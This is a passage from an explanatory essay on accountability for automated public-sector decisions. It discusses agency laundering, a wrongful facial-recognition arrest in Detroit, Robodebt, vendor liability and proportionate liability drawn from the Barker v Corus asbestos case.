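People can also shift blame to the machine. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) use the term "agency laundering" for when people obscure their own moral responsibility by having a technology take the action. A manager does this by telling a claimant that "the system" stopped the payment. Whether the manager blames the computer or the caseworker, the people who chose the system and set the workload escape attention.

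In Green's example, Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief and the companies behind the software blamed sloppy investigators. The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but they hadn't decided that the city should use the system.

### Who could have prevented the mistake, and who can repair it?

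Suppose the hypothetical agency's program counts back pay as wages and wrongly suspends 150 people a month. Four people or organisations might answer for it.

| Who | Could they have prevented it? | Can they repair it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The official who approved the suspension | Only if the file showed the back pay and there was time to read it | For one claimant, if the official can reverse a suspension |
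| The agency head | Yes, by testing the program on people with back pay | Yes, by stopping the program and rerunning every affected case |
| The minister | Perhaps, by asking for test results before approving the launch | Indirectly, by finding money for compensation or proposing a new law |
| The vendor | Yes, if it ignored the agency's instructions or hid a known fault | It can correct the software but can't restore payments |

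The main responsibility for a fault like this belongs to the agency head, who could have prevented it and can repair it for everyone. But agency heads leave, and a fault may surface years after the launch. The current head should then repair it, while the former head still has to explain the missing test.

An official should answer for carelessness, judged by what the file showed and how much time the official had. The test should be the same whether the official followed the computer or overrode it, so that agreeing isn't always the safer choice. Chiodo and colleagues would place sole liability on an individual overseer only for deliberate malice or serious negligence, and even then would ask why the system's designers had not built in a safeguard.

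Ministers rarely know about individual suspensions, but they make decisions that caseworkers can't, including whether a scheme goes ahead. Scott Morrison took the Robodebt proposal to Cabinet in 2015 as social services minister, and the Robodebt Royal Commission found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled. His department had earlier advised that the scheme needed new legislation, and he did not ask why that advice had changed. Morrison rejected the finding. A minister's apology or resignation may satisfy parliament, but claimants also need the government to pay them.

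The vendor's share of responsibility depends on who chose the rule. A company that faithfully programmed the agency's definition of income has done what the agency asked, but one that supplies a learned model and refuses to let the agency inspect it bears more of the responsibility, though the agency still chose to buy it. British law on self-driving cars offers a partial model. The think tank interface explains that the manufacturer or developer, not the person in charge of the car, is criminally liable for how it drives in self-driving mode. It also makes sense to shield caseworkers who had no effective control over a decision. But agencies, unlike car owners, often write the rules their software follows, so they shouldn't be able to pass all of their liability to a supplier.

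When several parties contributed to a mistake and nobody can tell whose error was decisive, Chiodo and colleagues suggest borrowing from British asbestos cases. In Barker v Corus (2006), the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the risk it had created for a worker who developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer. This divides the blame sensibly but can leave the victim without full compensation if one employer has gone bankrupt. Within three months, Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma so that a victim could recover the full amount from any responsible employer.

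Claimants need the same protection. If a wrong suspension costs a claimant $5,000 and the vendor is 40% responsible but insolvent, the claimant recovers only $3,000 under proportionate liability. The agency, not the claimant, chose the vendor, so the agency should pay the full $5,000 and try to recover $2,000 from the vendor.
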